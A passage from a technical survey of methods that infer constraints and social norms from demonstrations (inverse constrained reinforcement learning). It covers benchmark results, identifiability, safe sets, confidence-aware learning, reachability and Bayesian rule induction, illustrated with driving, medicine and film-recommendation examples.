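(average of ∇ log ζ over the demonstrations) − (average of ∇ log ζ over the policy's sequences),

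where ∇ denotes the gradient with respect to the network's parameters. This raises the scores of demonstrated steps and lowers the scores of steps that only the policy takes. Where the policy already behaves like the demonstrators, the two terms cancel. In the route example, the first policy mostly takes A, so the score of A falls. The next policy mostly takes B, and the score of B falls. The third takes C, as the demonstrators did, and the loop settles.

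A network this flexible can also forbid everything that the demonstrations do not contain, so Anwar and colleagues add a term that pushes all scores towards 1. Because training a new policy after every change would be slow, they reuse old sequences with corrective weights, and collect new ones once the current constraint implies behaviour too different from the old policy's. In tests on a simulated robot, both the weights and this cut-off were important for good results.

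Their experiments all used constructed constraints. In one experiment, an agent earns 3 points whenever it drives onto certain tiles of a track. An unconstrained agent moves back and forth on one tile, and the constraint learned from demonstrations of proper laps stopped this. In two others, simulated robots learned to stay out of an area behind their starting point, where walking backwards would have earned easy reward. The robots reached the demonstrator's level of reward, as did those trained by a rival method that adds a learned penalty to the reward.

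The two methods differed when the researchers gave the learned constraints to two new agents, a robot with two of its four legs disabled and a simple moving point with a different reward. Both agents did as well as an expert under the ICRL constraint. Under the rival method's constraint, they committed no violations but earned less than an agent that ignored the constraint, which suggests that the rival method's constraint was far too restrictive. The moving point succeeded partly because the researchers retrained the network on position alone, since the point has no legs or joints, and the true constraint depended only on position.

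### Norms that tolerate some violations, and outcomes that depend on chance

A hard constraint cannot explain a record in which people sometimes make the discouraged choice. Suppose two of ten trips use A and eight use B. The algorithm cannot forbid A, because some trips use it, but an unconstrained driver would choose A over B 73% of the time. A soft constraint can explain the record by giving A a cost of 1 and the other routes a cost of 0, and limiting the average cost to 0.2. The best policy under this limit takes A on 20% of trips and B on the rest.

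*Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) presents a method for inferring soft constraints when the reward is known. The method repeatedly adjusts the cost function, solving a constrained optimisation problem each time, until the agent behaves like the demonstrators. The paper applies it to synthetic tasks, robots and highway driving.

Demonstrations do not determine the cost and the limit separately, since a cost of 2 with a limit of 0.4 would produce the same trips. Designers have to fix one of the two. They also have to decide whether the norm allows an occasional trip by A, or forbids them all and the driver broke it twice. The trips are the same in both cases, so someone has to ask the driver or the people who set the norm.

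Chance causes a different problem, because the formula based on exp(R) is exact only if each action has only one possible outcome. Suppose a doctor can choose a risky treatment, worth 4 or −4 with equal probability, or a reliable one worth 1. If the formula weights each outcome by its probability, the risky treatment receives ½e⁴ + ½e⁻⁴, or about 27.3, and the reliable one receives e, or about 2.7. The model then predicts that an unconstrained doctor would choose the risky treatment 91% of the time, as if doctors could choose the outcome as well as the treatment. A doctor who chooses the reliable treatment because it is worth more on average will therefore seem to be following a rule against the risky one.

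Maximum causal entropy corrects this by basing each decision on the reward expected from it. The risky treatment has an expected reward of 0, so the model predicts the doctor would choose it only 27% of the time, and its absence from the records is much weaker evidence of a rule against it. Liu and colleagues' survey lists versions of this approach for discrete and continuous problems. In medicine and recommendation, where people's responses are never certain, designers should start from one of these versions.

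### What the 2022 benchmark measured

Early studies each used their own small test environments, which made their results hard to compare. Liu, Luo and colleagues (2022) built a shared set of tests in *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Five use simulated robots that must not cross a certain line, although crossing it would earn more reward. Two use simulated highway driving with a speed limit of 40 metres per second or a minimum distance of 20 metres from other cars.

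The surrounding traffic in the driving tests comes from recordings of German motorways, but the demonstrations come from artificial experts that the researchers trained to obey constraints they had written themselves. Nobody knows exactly which constraints the recorded drivers followed, so the researchers could not have scored constraints inferred from those drivers' behaviour.

The benchmark reports how often a policy breaks the true constraint at least once in an episode, and how much reward it collects before the first violation. The table gives both figures for four methods, averaged over 100 runs. The first adds a learned penalty to the reward, and the second trains a classifier to tell demonstrations from the policy's own behaviour. The third is the loop of Anwar and colleagues. The fourth, the benchmark team's own VICRL, learns a range of plausible constraints instead of a single one.

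| Task | Learned penalty | Classifier | ICRL loop | VICRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | 0% / 3,480 | 47% / 870 | 40% / 3,020 | 0% / 3,810 |
| Ant | 0% / 7,210 | 0% / 12,000 | 0% / 8,550 | 2% / 13,700 |
| Pendulum | 100% / 0.85 | 58% / 5.73 | 73% / 1.02 | 39% / 6.64 |
| Walker | 0% / 28 | 0% / 49 | 19% / 127 | 7% / 93 |
| Swimmer | 42% / 578 | 84% / 141 | 88% / 64 | 59% / 191 |
| Highway, speed | 14% / −19.3 | 33% / −0.3 | 31% / 1.0 | 24% / −0.9 |
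| Highway, distance | 19% / −17.0 | 33% / 3.8 | 41% / 2.2 | 31% / 4.6 |

No method did well on every task, even though each constraint was a simple limit on one quantity. The ICRL loop broke the constraint in 40% of half-cheetah episodes, although Anwar and colleagues had reported expert-level results on that task with their own implementation. In the highway rows, the learned penalty led to the fewest violations, but the car drove so badly that its reward was strongly negative, which is why the violation rate should be reported with the reward.

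Liu and colleagues also corrupted the half-cheetah demonstrations so that 20%, 50% or 80% of them contained violations. All the methods got worse as this share rose. The ICRL loop was the most robust to bad demonstrations, though its performance fell sharply at 80%. Random noise in the robot's movements did little harm until it reached the highest of three levels. Moderate noise reduced violations for some methods by making the learned constraints stricter.

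Both measures assess how a policy behaves in the environment where it learned the constraint, but they do not directly test whether the constraint is correct. A robot that hardly moves will not cross the line, whatever it has learned, and a constraint that works in one environment may fail when the reward changes.

### Does the constraint have to be separate from the reward?

The ICRL loop is difficult to train because it simultaneously adjusts the policy, the cost function c and a multiplier λ that weights the cost. *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth, 2024) argues that the multiplier is often unnecessary. The policy maximises r − λc, where r is the known reward, so λ and c matter only through their product. If the set of possible cost functions includes every positive multiple of each of its members, the learner can absorb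 λ into c. The problem then reduces to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with part of the reward already known.

The condition excludes networks whose output must stay between 0 and 1, like the one Anwar and colleagues use, because doubling such an output can take it out of range. Hugessen and colleagues therefore set no upper limit on the cost, but penalise any cost on demonstrated steps, which should have zero cost if the demonstrators obeyed the norm.

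On the benchmark's five robot tasks, their full method earned more reward than the ICRL loop and generally broke the constraints less often. However, the two methods also used different algorithms to train their policies, which could explain part of the difference. Results varied widely between runs, and Hugessen and colleagues do not conclude that IRL is always better. But their experiments give little reason to think the extra multiplier helps when the environment stays the same.

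The argument for a separate constraint depends on what happens when the environment changes. Yue, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Constraint Inference in Safety-Critical Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare an explicit constraint with reward correction, which adds a learned term to the reward and then maximises the sum. They prove upper bounds on the number of samples each approach needs. Ignoring other constants, the bound for an explicit constraint is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − γ)², where γ is the discount factor. This factor is 100 for γ = 0.9 and 10,000 for γ = 0.99.

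Inferring an explicit constraint takes more data because the learner has to work out which of the actions that demonstrators avoided would have earned more reward than the ones they took. Only those actions can be inferred to be forbidden, since demonstrators had no reason to take the others. If an avoided action would have earned only slightly more, detecting the difference takes many samples. However, the comparison is between upper bounds, so it does not prove that the real difference in data requirements is as large as these factors.

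In return, the explicit constraint transfers better. Yue and colleagues prove that a change in the reward or in the effects of actions can cancel a learned correction. This happened in the earlier detour example, where a learned penalty of 1.5 on the short path was no longer enough once the detour's reward fell from 9 to 8.

Hugessen and colleagues answer this kind of objection by noting that their learned term is a cost function and can be used as one. In the new environment, the system keeps the cost of 1.5 but looks for a new multiplier, λ, that satisfies the constraint. The short path still earns 10 before the penalty, so any λ above 4/3 makes the detour the best choice again. The two papers are therefore compatible. Designers can learn the term by ordinary IRL, provided that it is zero for permitted choices and positive for forbidden ones, and then enforce it as a constraint. If they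 instead leave the old correction in the reward, it may be too small in a new environment.

An online recommender can make this mistake even if its environment never changes, because its reward estimates keep changing as it learns. Behavior Constrained Thompson Sampling fixes the norm weight in advance, so it has the same weakness as a fixed correction.

An explicit constraint also has limits. In the earlier example, the constraint left route D open because hardly anyone would have wanted to take it. If a new bridge makes D the fastest route, the old trips don't show whether the norm allows people to take it. Demonstrations from several tasks would cover more such cases, and Kim, Swamy and colleagues use them to learn one shared constraint in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*.

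A learned constraint may also describe more than the norm. According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), constraint learning recovers the states from which failure is inevitable, not just the failures themselves. For example, a careful driver avoids both hitting a wall and approaching it too fast to stop. The learned constraint therefore depends on the brakes of the car that produced the data, and would be too strict for a car with better brakes and too lenient for one with worse brakes.

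### Estimating safety without recovering the constraint

Some researchers avoid identifying a constraint by learning safe behaviour directly. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2025), in *Learning safe, constrained policies via imitation learning*, maximise reward while limiting how far the policy may depart from the demonstrations. In practice, they measure departure by how improbable the demonstrated actions are under the policy, which is also the standard measure in behaviour cloning. An automatically adjusted multiplier sets the weight of this measure relative to reward. As with cloning, the measure gives the policy little guidance in situations the demonstrators never faced.

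Their 2026 algorithm, SafeQIL, addresses those unfamiliar situations. A network estimates φ(s), the probability that a state belongs among the demonstrated ones. The agent then receives

φ(s) × task reward + (1 − φ(s)) × log φ(s).

In familiar states this is nearly the ordinary reward. In unfamiliar ones the second term becomes a penalty, about −4.6 when φ is 0.01. The algorithm also limits the long-term value it assigns to an action in an unfamiliar state, using the value of a demonstrated step as a ceiling. An agent that has strayed can still improve its prospects by returning to familiar states. (The description says that the ceiling comes from the closest demonstrated state, but the printed formula selects the state with the lowest similarity, which is presumably a slip.)

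Papadopoulos and Vouros tested SafeQIL on four simulated tasks, using 40 demonstrations per task, which people recorded with a keyboard. The simulator's designers defined the safety costs, and the demonstrators incurred none. The table gives the average reward and safety cost per episode. The unconstrained agent uses the same underlying learning algorithm as SafeQIL.

| Task | Unconstrained | VICRL | SafeQIL | People |
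|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a goal | 27.5 / 49 | 21.9 / 63 | 5.3 / 34 | 11.4 / 0 |
| Circle within a boundary | 58.8 / 392 | 26.3 / 5 | 27.1 / 29 | 24.3 / 0 |
| Press buttons | 19.5 / 299 | −14.1 / 35 | −3.8 / 70 | 14.1 / 0 |
| Push an object | 1.5 / 245 | −9.1 / 56 | −0.6 / 57 | 7.5 / 0 |

SafeQIL reduced the cost on every task by 30% to 92%, and had lower costs than the ICRL loop in nearly every comparison. VICRL was safer on the circling and button tasks, but its reward collapsed on the two object-handling tasks. On the goal task, VICRL and one version of the ICRL loop had higher costs than the unconstrained agent in the table. The table's comparison exaggerates their failure, because both build on a different learning algorithm from that agent's. Without any constraint, that algorithm had costs of 57 to 61 on this task, and neither method made it safer.

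The evidence that SafeQIL's ceiling on values helps is weak. Without the ceiling, the average safety cost on the goal task was slightly lower, at 29 instead of 34, although it varied much more across the three training runs. The comparison with people is more informative, because they finished every task without any safety cost and earned more reward than SafeQIL on all but the circling task.

Unfamiliarity is also a poor substitute for a norm when the system must find new options. A recommender has to suggest films that the parent never played, and most of them may be acceptable. SafeQIL would treat an unfamiliar comedy and an unfamiliar horror film alike unless their descriptions made the comedy look more like the parent's choices. SafeQIL also never produces a constraint, so the parent has no rule to inspect or correct.

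## Choosing demonstrations and checking what they can establish

Methods that learn a norm from recorded behaviour have to distinguish options people ruled out from options they merely never took. More data of the same kind often doesn't help with this, so it matters a great deal which demonstrations designers collect.

### When an avoided choice is evidence

Suppose a hospital porter takes 12 minutes to carry samples to the laboratory along a corridor, although a shortcut through rooms 1, 2 and 3 would take 8. A rule against entering one of those rooms would explain the detour, but so would a door locked that day, a liking for the route past the canteen, habit, or not knowing about the shortcut. The detour is evidence of a norm only if the porter knew about the shortcut, could have used it, and would have served their own goal better by doing so.

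Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, built a method for robots on this reasoning. They assume the designers know the demonstrator's objective and which movements were possible. If a demonstration is the best permitted way to do a task under that objective, then every better way that is physically possible must break some unknown rule. Their algorithm makes random changes to a demonstration to find better paths, then looks for a set of forbidden places that includes at least one place on each of these better paths and none on any demonstrated path.

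When the porter passes up a more efficient path, we learn only that something along it is forbidden. From the trip to the laboratory, the forbidden room could be 1, 2 or 3, and repeating that trip would not narrow it down. If the porter crosses rooms 1 and 3 on a different errand, only room 2 is left.

People also seldom find the best route. Chou and colleagues allow a demonstration to cost up to 1 + δ times as much as the best permitted one, so only alternatives that cost less than the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ can be inferred to be forbidden. If porters take up to 20% longer than they need to, the 12-minute walk is evidence only against routes that take less than 10 minutes, and an 11-minute route may be acceptable.

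When people choose with some randomness, repeated demonstrations help distinguish a norm from chance, and they help more when the avoided option was attractive. If someone who doesn't follow the norm would choose the option with probability q, they would avoid it by chance in all of n independent choices with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. Bringing this below 5% takes 3 choices if q is 67%, 11 if q is 24%, and about 1,800 if q is one in 600. Trips by a single porter with a fixed habit are not independent, so eleven of them may provide little more evidence than one.

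### Pooling different tasks

The multi-task method of Kim and colleagues applies the porter's second errand on a larger scale. They treat inference as a game between a policy player and a constraint player. Given a candidate constraint, the policy player finds the most rewarding policy that obeys it, separately for each task. The constraint player then chooses the cost function c that maximises the average, over all tasks and all rounds so far, of

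J(π, c) − J(π_E, c),

where J(π, c) is the expected total cost of the learner's policy π, and J(π_E, c) is the demonstrator's. A further term keeps c from changing too abruptly between rounds. In the example, the first policy takes the shortcut, so rooms 1 to 3 become costly. Once the second errand is included, a cost on rooms 1 and 3 falls on the demonstrator too, so only a cost on room 2 still separates them.

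For a single task, Kim and colleagues prove that one of the constraints their method finds as it runs leads to a policy that earns at least the demonstrator's reward and, after enough rounds, violates the true norm hardly any more than the demonstrator does. The guarantee covers only behaviour on that task. A constraint is identifiable if the demonstrations fit no other. Two constraints that differ only in states nobody visits lead to the same behaviour, so the data cannot determine which is right.

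Kim and colleagues give conditions under which a single linear cost can be identified up to scale. The conditions require as many independent demonstrator policies as there are state-action pairs, which is 100 for a 25-square grid with four possible moves. Every demonstrator must also behave optimally, go right up to the norm's limit, and stay away from all the other limits on what is possible.

The last requirement is harder to meet than it looks. An optimal demonstrator can end up on the norm's limit and away from every other limit only if their reward rises in exactly the direction that the norm blocks. Similarly, someone pushing against a long fence slides along it until something else stops them, unless they push straight at it. Demonstrators with different goals would not all have rewards that rise in that direction. Kim and colleagues consider exact identification too strong an aim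 for realistic problems.

They therefore prove a weaker result for tasks drawn at random from a fixed distribution. With enough tasks, the learned constraint leads to policies that are nearly as safe and rewarding as the demonstrators', on average over new tasks from the same distribution. The number of tasks needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidate constraints and with the inverse square of the tolerated error. Ignoring a constant factor, comparing 1,000 candidates to within a tenth of the largest possible difference in cost, with 95% confidence, takes about 1,000 tasks.

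The main experiment needed only ten tasks. A simulated four-legged robot had to cross a maze from the left side to different squares in the rightmost column. The robot could walk through the walls, but each step inside one incurred a penalty that the learner never saw. From a single task, the method inferred nonexistent walls that would have blocked more than half of the ten tasks. Learning ten separate constraints and then averaging them, or taking the strictest value for each square, also failed. Learning one constraint from all ten tasks together recovered the walls approximately.

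The separate constraints probably failed because each one marks the squares its own demonstrator didn't visit as possibly forbidden. A square that only one task needs is therefore marked by the other nine constraints. In the pooled data, a single visit is evidence that the square is allowed.

### When nobody knows what the demonstrators wanted

These methods require knowing each demonstrator's reward, which is unrealistic for a parent choosing films. In *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023) avoid this requirement by drawing conclusions only from what people did, not from the options they didn't take.

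Suppose a parent limits the average amount of violence and of screen time per evening. The family's evenings average 0 minutes of violence and 60 minutes of screen time in term time, and 20 and 120 minutes in the holidays. If both patterns respect the parent's limits, so does any blend of them, such as 10 and 90, because a weighted average of numbers within a limit is also within it. The method takes all such blends of the demonstrated patterns as its safe set. This set can be written as a list of linear constraints, and the system maximises its own reward within them.

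Lindner and colleagues prove that every policy in this set is safe if the demonstrations were. They also prove that no larger set has this guarantee, because for any policy outside this set, some norm fits all the demonstrations and forbids that policy.

Both results assume that the true costs are linear in features the designers have chosen. Suppose one doctor gives every patient drug A, another gives every patient drug B, and an unstated norm forbids giving both together. If the features count only how often each drug appears, then giving both drugs to half of the patients produces the same counts as giving A to one half and B to the other. The method would therefore permit the dangerous combination. A third feature that counts joint prescriptions solves the problem, but the designers have to think to include it.

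In the earlier example, a driver may take route A on 20% of trips, and A has a reward of −2 and B of −3. A penalty of 1 on A makes the two routes equally good, so always taking A, which breaks the limit, is also optimal. Lindner and colleagues prove that in some problems every reward that IRL could infer permits unsafe behaviour in this way. They also show that sometimes no single penalty explains the demonstrations of two different tasks. Kim and colleagues reply that this second result does not affect their method, because they rescale the learned cost for each task.

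Lindner and colleagues tested their method in grid worlds and in a driving simulation, with artificial demonstrators. In one driving test, the demonstrations contained only left and right turns at a crossroads, but the car had to go straight. In another, the demonstrators drove among cautious drivers and the learner among aggressive ones. The method remained safe in both tests, while the IRL methods often broke speed limits and followed other cars too closely. But it needed around 200 demonstrations to earn a high reward. With few demonstrations, the optimiser sometimes found no policy inside the safe set, and the car then stood still before the junction.

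Each demonstration here is a whole pattern of behaviour, which the designers have to estimate from recorded sequences. Lindner and colleagues give a formula for how many sequences are sufficient. With ten features, three constraints, 200 demonstrators and a discount factor of 0.9, about 1,900 sequences from each demonstrator are enough to keep any excess cost below 5% of its maximum with 95% confidence. If each sequence is one evening of television, few families will have watched that many under one consistent rule.

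Kim and colleagues object that a learner restricted to blends of past behaviour may perform very badly on a new task. The driving results only partly address this objection, because the safe set must still contain something useful for the new task. A recommender using this method could serve a family without inferring the reasons for the parent's choices, but it could never suggest an evening that was more extreme in any feature than those on record.

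### Testing whether there are enough demonstrations

Most methods return a constraint no matter how few demonstrations they receive. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets the designer set a confidence level, such as 90%, and makes the constraint stricter when there are few demonstrations.

The network compares a new sequence of actions with each demonstration and converts the similarities into fractional counts for and against the sequence being acceptable. These counts define a beta distribution over the share of people who would judge the sequence safe. The sequence's score is the value that the true share exceeds with a chosen confidence, rather than the distribution's average. With n counts in favour and none against, the score at 90% confidence is 0.1^(1/(n+1)), which is 0.32 for n = 1, 0.79 for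 n = 9 and 0.98 for n = 99. The same sequence therefore scores higher as similar acceptable demonstrations accumulate.

To test whether the data suffice, the designer sets a confidence level and a minimum reward, and the system trains a policy under the resulting constraint. If the policy earns less than the minimum, the designer collects more demonstrations and tries again.

Subramanian and colleagues tested the method on a simulated walking task with 100, 200 and 300 demonstrations and the confidence set to 80%. The final share of episodes with a violation was below 20% each time, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. On a pendulum task where the other methods also perform poorly, violations stayed well above the intended level, so the confidence setting does not guarantee that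 violations will stay within that level.

Even the successful runs test the stated claim only indirectly. A confidence of 80% should mean an 80% chance that the learned constraint is at least as strict as the true one, but the experiments measure whether fewer than 20% of episodes contain a violation. A constraint that is too lenient only in places the policy rarely visits would pass this check. Subramanian and colleagues also assume that the demonstrators never make mistakes, so a shared mistake raises confidence in the wrong constraint.

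The reward test can mislead because obeying the norm can itself lower reward, even when there are enough demonstrations. In the warfarin experiment described earlier, obeying the norm meant withholding treatment from about a quarter of patients. A designer who set the minimum reward too high there would keep collecting demonstrations forever. The test can indicate that more examples are needed, but not which ones. If the existing demonstrations all come from one task, another hundred of the same kind may add little.

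### Generated alternatives in place of unsafe data

Examples of forbidden behaviour would make inference much easier, but collecting them could mean crashing cars or harming patients. Zhang and colleagues instead use the generated alternatives mentioned earlier. They first train a model, on the demonstrations alone, to predict how each action changes the state. They then take short stretches of a demonstration, randomly perturb the actions, and use the model to predict where both the original and the perturbed actions lead. If the perturbed actions earn more reward, they train the constraint to forbid them.

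An alternative may earn more reward for a few steps but leave the system in a bad position, as when a driver accelerates towards a red light. Zhang and colleagues therefore add the estimated value of the final state to each version's reward.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the altered stretch has a higher total than the original and every step in it is permitted. The demonstrator could then have followed it, continued in the best permitted way from its end, and done better than the demonstration. But the demonstration was the best permitted behaviour, so at least one step in the altered stretch must be forbidden.

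The proof assumes a perfectly optimal demonstrator, an exact model and exact values for the final states, none of which the method has in practice. It also shows only that one step is forbidden, as with the porter's three rooms, while the training raises the average cost of the whole stretch, so harmless steps can acquire a cost. Zhang and colleagues report that many of the states along these stretches were forbidden, which makes averaging reasonable in their tests.

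In four simulated mazes, the area that their method marked as forbidden overlapped the true forbidden area by 71% on average, measured as the area they share divided by the total area they cover. The best competing method that also received demonstrations that could contain violations reached 43%. The comparison treats the 15% of positions that each method penalized most as forbidden, so it measures how well each method locates the forbidden area but not how well it estimates the area's size.

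On five robot tasks, the new method learned its constraint from 50,000 safe steps. The same comparison method used those steps plus another 200,000 from policies that could break the norm. The new method still reduced violations by 35% to 97%, but it earned less reward on three of the tasks.

Designers who know the form of the norm need much less data. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues specified that the constraint was a limit on a robot's position and had the system estimate its value. From one demonstration, the system estimated a limit of −2.98 for one robot, close to the true value of −3. For another robot with the same limit, the estimate was −2.05, and that robot's demonstrations also fitted the conditions for optimal behaviour less well.

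### Constraints that depend on what the demonstrator could do

Even ideal demonstrations may not reveal the norm itself, because a learned constraint also covers the states from which failure is inevitable. Let F be the set of failures, such as hitting a wall, and let B contain F together with every state from which the demonstrator can no longer be sure of avoiding F. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* first proves that demonstrations cannot distinguish a rule against F from a rule against B.

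1. A demonstrator who reliably avoids F never enters B, because from there nothing they do can ensure that they avoid F.
2. Anyone who never enters B also avoids F, because B contains F.
3. The two rules therefore permit the same policies, and whatever the reward, the best permitted policy is the same under both.

The second half shows which of the two the inference finds.

4. Start with a learner that has no constraint and whose choices include some randomness. It visits every state at least occasionally, including those in B.
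5. Suppose the demonstrators' choices are random in the same way. They visit every state outside B at least occasionally, and never one inside it.
6. The best classifier for telling the two apart scores each state by the logarithm of the learner's visits divided by the demonstrators'. This is infinite inside B and finite everywhere else, so the states it forbids are exactly those in B.

Step 5 assumes that the demonstrators visit every harmless state. Real demonstrators miss many of them, and the method gives these an infinite score too. The theorem describes the best case, in which the only extra states the method forbids are those that lead to failure.

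A constraint learned from one car can fit another badly because cars differ in stopping distance. A car that brakes at a constant rate a from speed v needs a distance of v²/(2a) to stop. At 20 m/s, a car that can brake at 5 m/s² needs 40 m, and one that can brake at 8 m/s² needs 25 m. At that speed, a careful driver stays at least 40 m from a wall in the first car and at least 25 m in the second.

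A constraint learned from the first car would keep the second 15 m further from the wall than necessary. A constraint learned from the second car would let the first travel at 20 m/s only 30 m from the wall, where it can no longer stop. Whether it crashes depends on how the system enforces the constraint. The car will crash if the system checks only the current state, but a system that plans ahead using a model of the car's own brakes will predict that the car is bound to enter the forbidden region, and will start braking at 40 m. According to the paper, such planning can make the system too cautious in other problems, because it treats states that the old car could not escape as failures for the new car, even when the new car could escape them.

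The same could happen in medicine. Doctors at a hospital with an intensive care unit may use a drug whose side effects need immediate treatment, while doctors at a small clinic never do. A constraint inferred from the clinic's records would deny the drug to hospital patients, and one inferred from the hospital's records would allow its use at the clinic.

The paper tests the theorem on a simulated car driving round a circular obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations with different starts and goals. One version of the car could turn and change speed about twice as sharply as the other. The constraint learned from the more agile car roughly matched the obstacle, and the one learned from the other car covered a larger area, as the theory predicts. Both resembled the regions that a standard numerical method calculated. The evidence for this resemblance is mostly visual, because the accuracy scores,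 according to their caption, are comparisons with the obstacle itself. The paper gives arguments for its claims about transfer between cars but does not test those claims.

In *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning*, Yang and Sibai (2025) applied the result by using a learned constraint to label simulated states as safe or unsafe. They then trained a filter on those labels to override dangerous actions. The table compares this filter with one trained on the true labels, listing first the share of runs that ended in a collision, then the share that reached the goal.

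| Simulated task | Labels from the learned constraint | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Moving point | 0% / 80.6% | 0% / 86.2% |
| Inverted pendulum | 0.2% / 99.8% | 0.6% / 99.4% |
| Car | 1.8% / 97.6% | 0.3% / 99.6% |
| Quadrotor | 17.1% / 77.2% | 1.5% / 98.0% |

The learned labels worked almost as well as the true ones for the pendulum and the car, but the quadrotor crashed about eleven times as often. A slower training procedure reduced its collision rate to 9.3%. In the first task, the learned constraint forbade open space far from the obstacle because the demonstrators had stayed near the middle.

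One remedy is to collect demonstrations from systems with different abilities, learn a constraint from each, and forbid only what all the constraints forbid. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* suggests this as future work. For the two cars, the combined constraint would start at 25 m, and adding cars with better brakes would move it closer to the wall. The combined constraint approaches the norm itself, but a system using it needs an accurate model of its own abilities to stay safe.

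### Demonstrators who err or disagree

The harm from a mistaken demonstration depends on the method. The greedy algorithm of the previous section cannot forbid anything that appears in even one demonstration. In the method of Lindner and colleagues, a single unsafe pattern enlarges the safe set. An optimiser is likely to choose a point in the added region, because breaking the norm often increases the reward and, with a linear reward, some corner of the set is always among the best choices.

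Kim and colleagues' guarantee compares the learner with the demonstrators, so the demonstrators need not be optimal. When the researchers added random noise to the demonstrators' actions, the method no longer recovered the exact constraint, but the resulting policy earned more reward than the demonstrators and was just as safe. However, if the demonstrators break the norm in 5% of cases, a learner that does the same still satisfies the guarantee.

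*Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* uses a mixture model to group demonstrations when demonstrators want different things. The algorithm first estimates how likely each group is to have produced each demonstration. If two groups are equally common and a demonstrated route has a probability of 0.3 under one group's preferences and 0.02 under the other's, it belongs to the first group with a probability of 94%. The algorithm then re-estimates each group's preferences, giving more weight to the demonstrations that probably belong to that group. Finally, it adds prohibitions shared by all groups that make the full set of demonstrations more likely, and repeats these steps.

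The test used 20 unlabelled routes through a small grid, half from a simulated walker who liked grass and half from one who liked rocks. Neither could enter water. The algorithm recovered both sets of preferences and marked the water as forbidden, but it also marked some ordinary squares that neither walker had visited.

The mixture contributed little to finding the norm. Over 50 repetitions, a version that assumed a single group found 93.5% of the forbidden squares, and 85.7% of the squares it marked were forbidden. The version with two groups found 95.5%, and 86.9% of the squares it marked were forbidden. Both differences are much smaller than the variation between repetitions. The designer also has to specify the number of groups in advance.

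The model assumes that everyone follows the same norm, and it treats only states that no demonstrator visited as possibly forbidden. If one family forbids horror films and another watches them, a model fitted to their pooled data will treat horror as permitted for both, which is too lenient for the first family. A mixture model could give each group its own constraint, but each constraint would rest on less data, and anything a small group had never tried would look forbidden. Recording which household each example came from removes the need to guess the groups, but it doesn't show whether a household avoids something because of a rule or because of taste.

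### Choosing the next example

A designer with a limited budget for new examples could proceed as follows.

1. List the choices whose status is in doubt. Work out what the system would do if each were permitted and if it were forbidden, and drop those for which the answer is the same.
2. For each remaining choice, count the occasions on which someone knew about it, could have taken it and would have gained by it. If (1 − q)ⁿ is above 5%, their avoidance could easily be chance.
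3. Find a task in which the doubtful choice would clearly be the best option, and record several people doing it independently. If they take it, it is probably permitted. If they all avoid it, ask one or two of them why, since a locked door and a rule look the same in the data.
4. If no such task exists, or if it would be dangerous, ask someone directly whether the choice is acceptable. As the film experiment suggested, the questions should not favour options that the system already thinks acceptable.
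5. Record who provided each example, what they were trying to achieve and what equipment or help they had. Keep people with different abilities or different household rules apart until their choices on the same task have been compared.
6. Infer the constraint again and return to the first step, until no doubtful choice would change what the system does.

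## Inferring norms as explicit rules

The methods of the last two sections mostly express a norm as a penalty on states or actions, often computed by a neural network. A parent can't read such a network or delete the part that is wrong. Other methods keep a list of possible rules, such as "no horror films" or "no films after nine", and update the probability of each one from what people do and how others react to it.

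### Updating the probability of a rule

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, developed this approach for Markov games, which are MDPs in which several agents' actions jointly determine what happens next. Their learner joins a simulated community that gathers apples beside a river, and it starts with 68 candidate rules. Some are prohibitions, such as not stepping onto a cell with apples in someone else's territory. Others are obligations with a trigger, a goal and a deadline. For example, when the river is more than 30% polluted, an agent in the cleaner role must clean it within 20 steps. The learner assumes that everyone follows the same rules while otherwise pursuing their own reward.

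For each candidate, the learner calculates how probable an observed action would be if that rule were in force. It first estimates Q(s, a), the total reward an agent can expect from taking action a in state s and planning well afterwards, minus a cost for breaking the rule. The probability of an action is proportional to exp(Q). Bayes' rule then gives

new odds of the rule = old odds × P(action | rule) / P(action | no rule).

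This example of an update uses invented numbers. An agent can take an apple from a neighbour's territory, walk further to one of its own, or wait. Breaking the rule against taking a neighbour's apples carries a penalty of 4.

| Action | Q, no rule | Probability | Q, rule in force | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take the neighbour's apple | 2 | 66.5% | −2 | 3.5% |
| Take its own apple | 1 | 24.5% | 1 | 70.5% |
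| Wait | 0 | 9.0% | 0 | 25.9% |

The learner starts by giving the rule a probability of 5%. When it sees the agent take its own apple, the odds rise by a factor of 70.5/24.5, or about 2.9, and the probability becomes 13%. After six such observations it is 97%. If an agent then takes a neighbour's apple, the probability falls to 61%. The greedy algorithm described earlier could never adopt the rule after that single violation, but here a few more compliant choices bring the probability back up.

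Sanctions, meaning other people's expressions of approval or disapproval, can turn a violation from evidence against a norm into evidence for it. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan don't include sanctions in their experiments, but they point out that a sanction is evidence that a norm exists as well as a reason to obey it. Suppose the community punishes 80% of violations and mistakenly punishes 2% of permitted acts. If the agent takes the neighbour's apple and is punished, the odds that the rule exists rise by a factor of about 2.1. If nobody reacts, the odds fall to about a hundredth of their previous value.

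According to *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality*, a sanction often has its main effect on people who see it or hear about it later, rather than on the person who receives it. A recommender could similarly learn what to show a child when a parent switches off a film that an older sibling chose, provided that the same rule applies to both children. But sanctions are rare in a well-behaved household. Cranefield, Meneguzzi and colleagues note that inferring norms from sanctions works well when sanctions are common and is harder when people mostly comply. A learner therefore needs to use compliance as evidence too.

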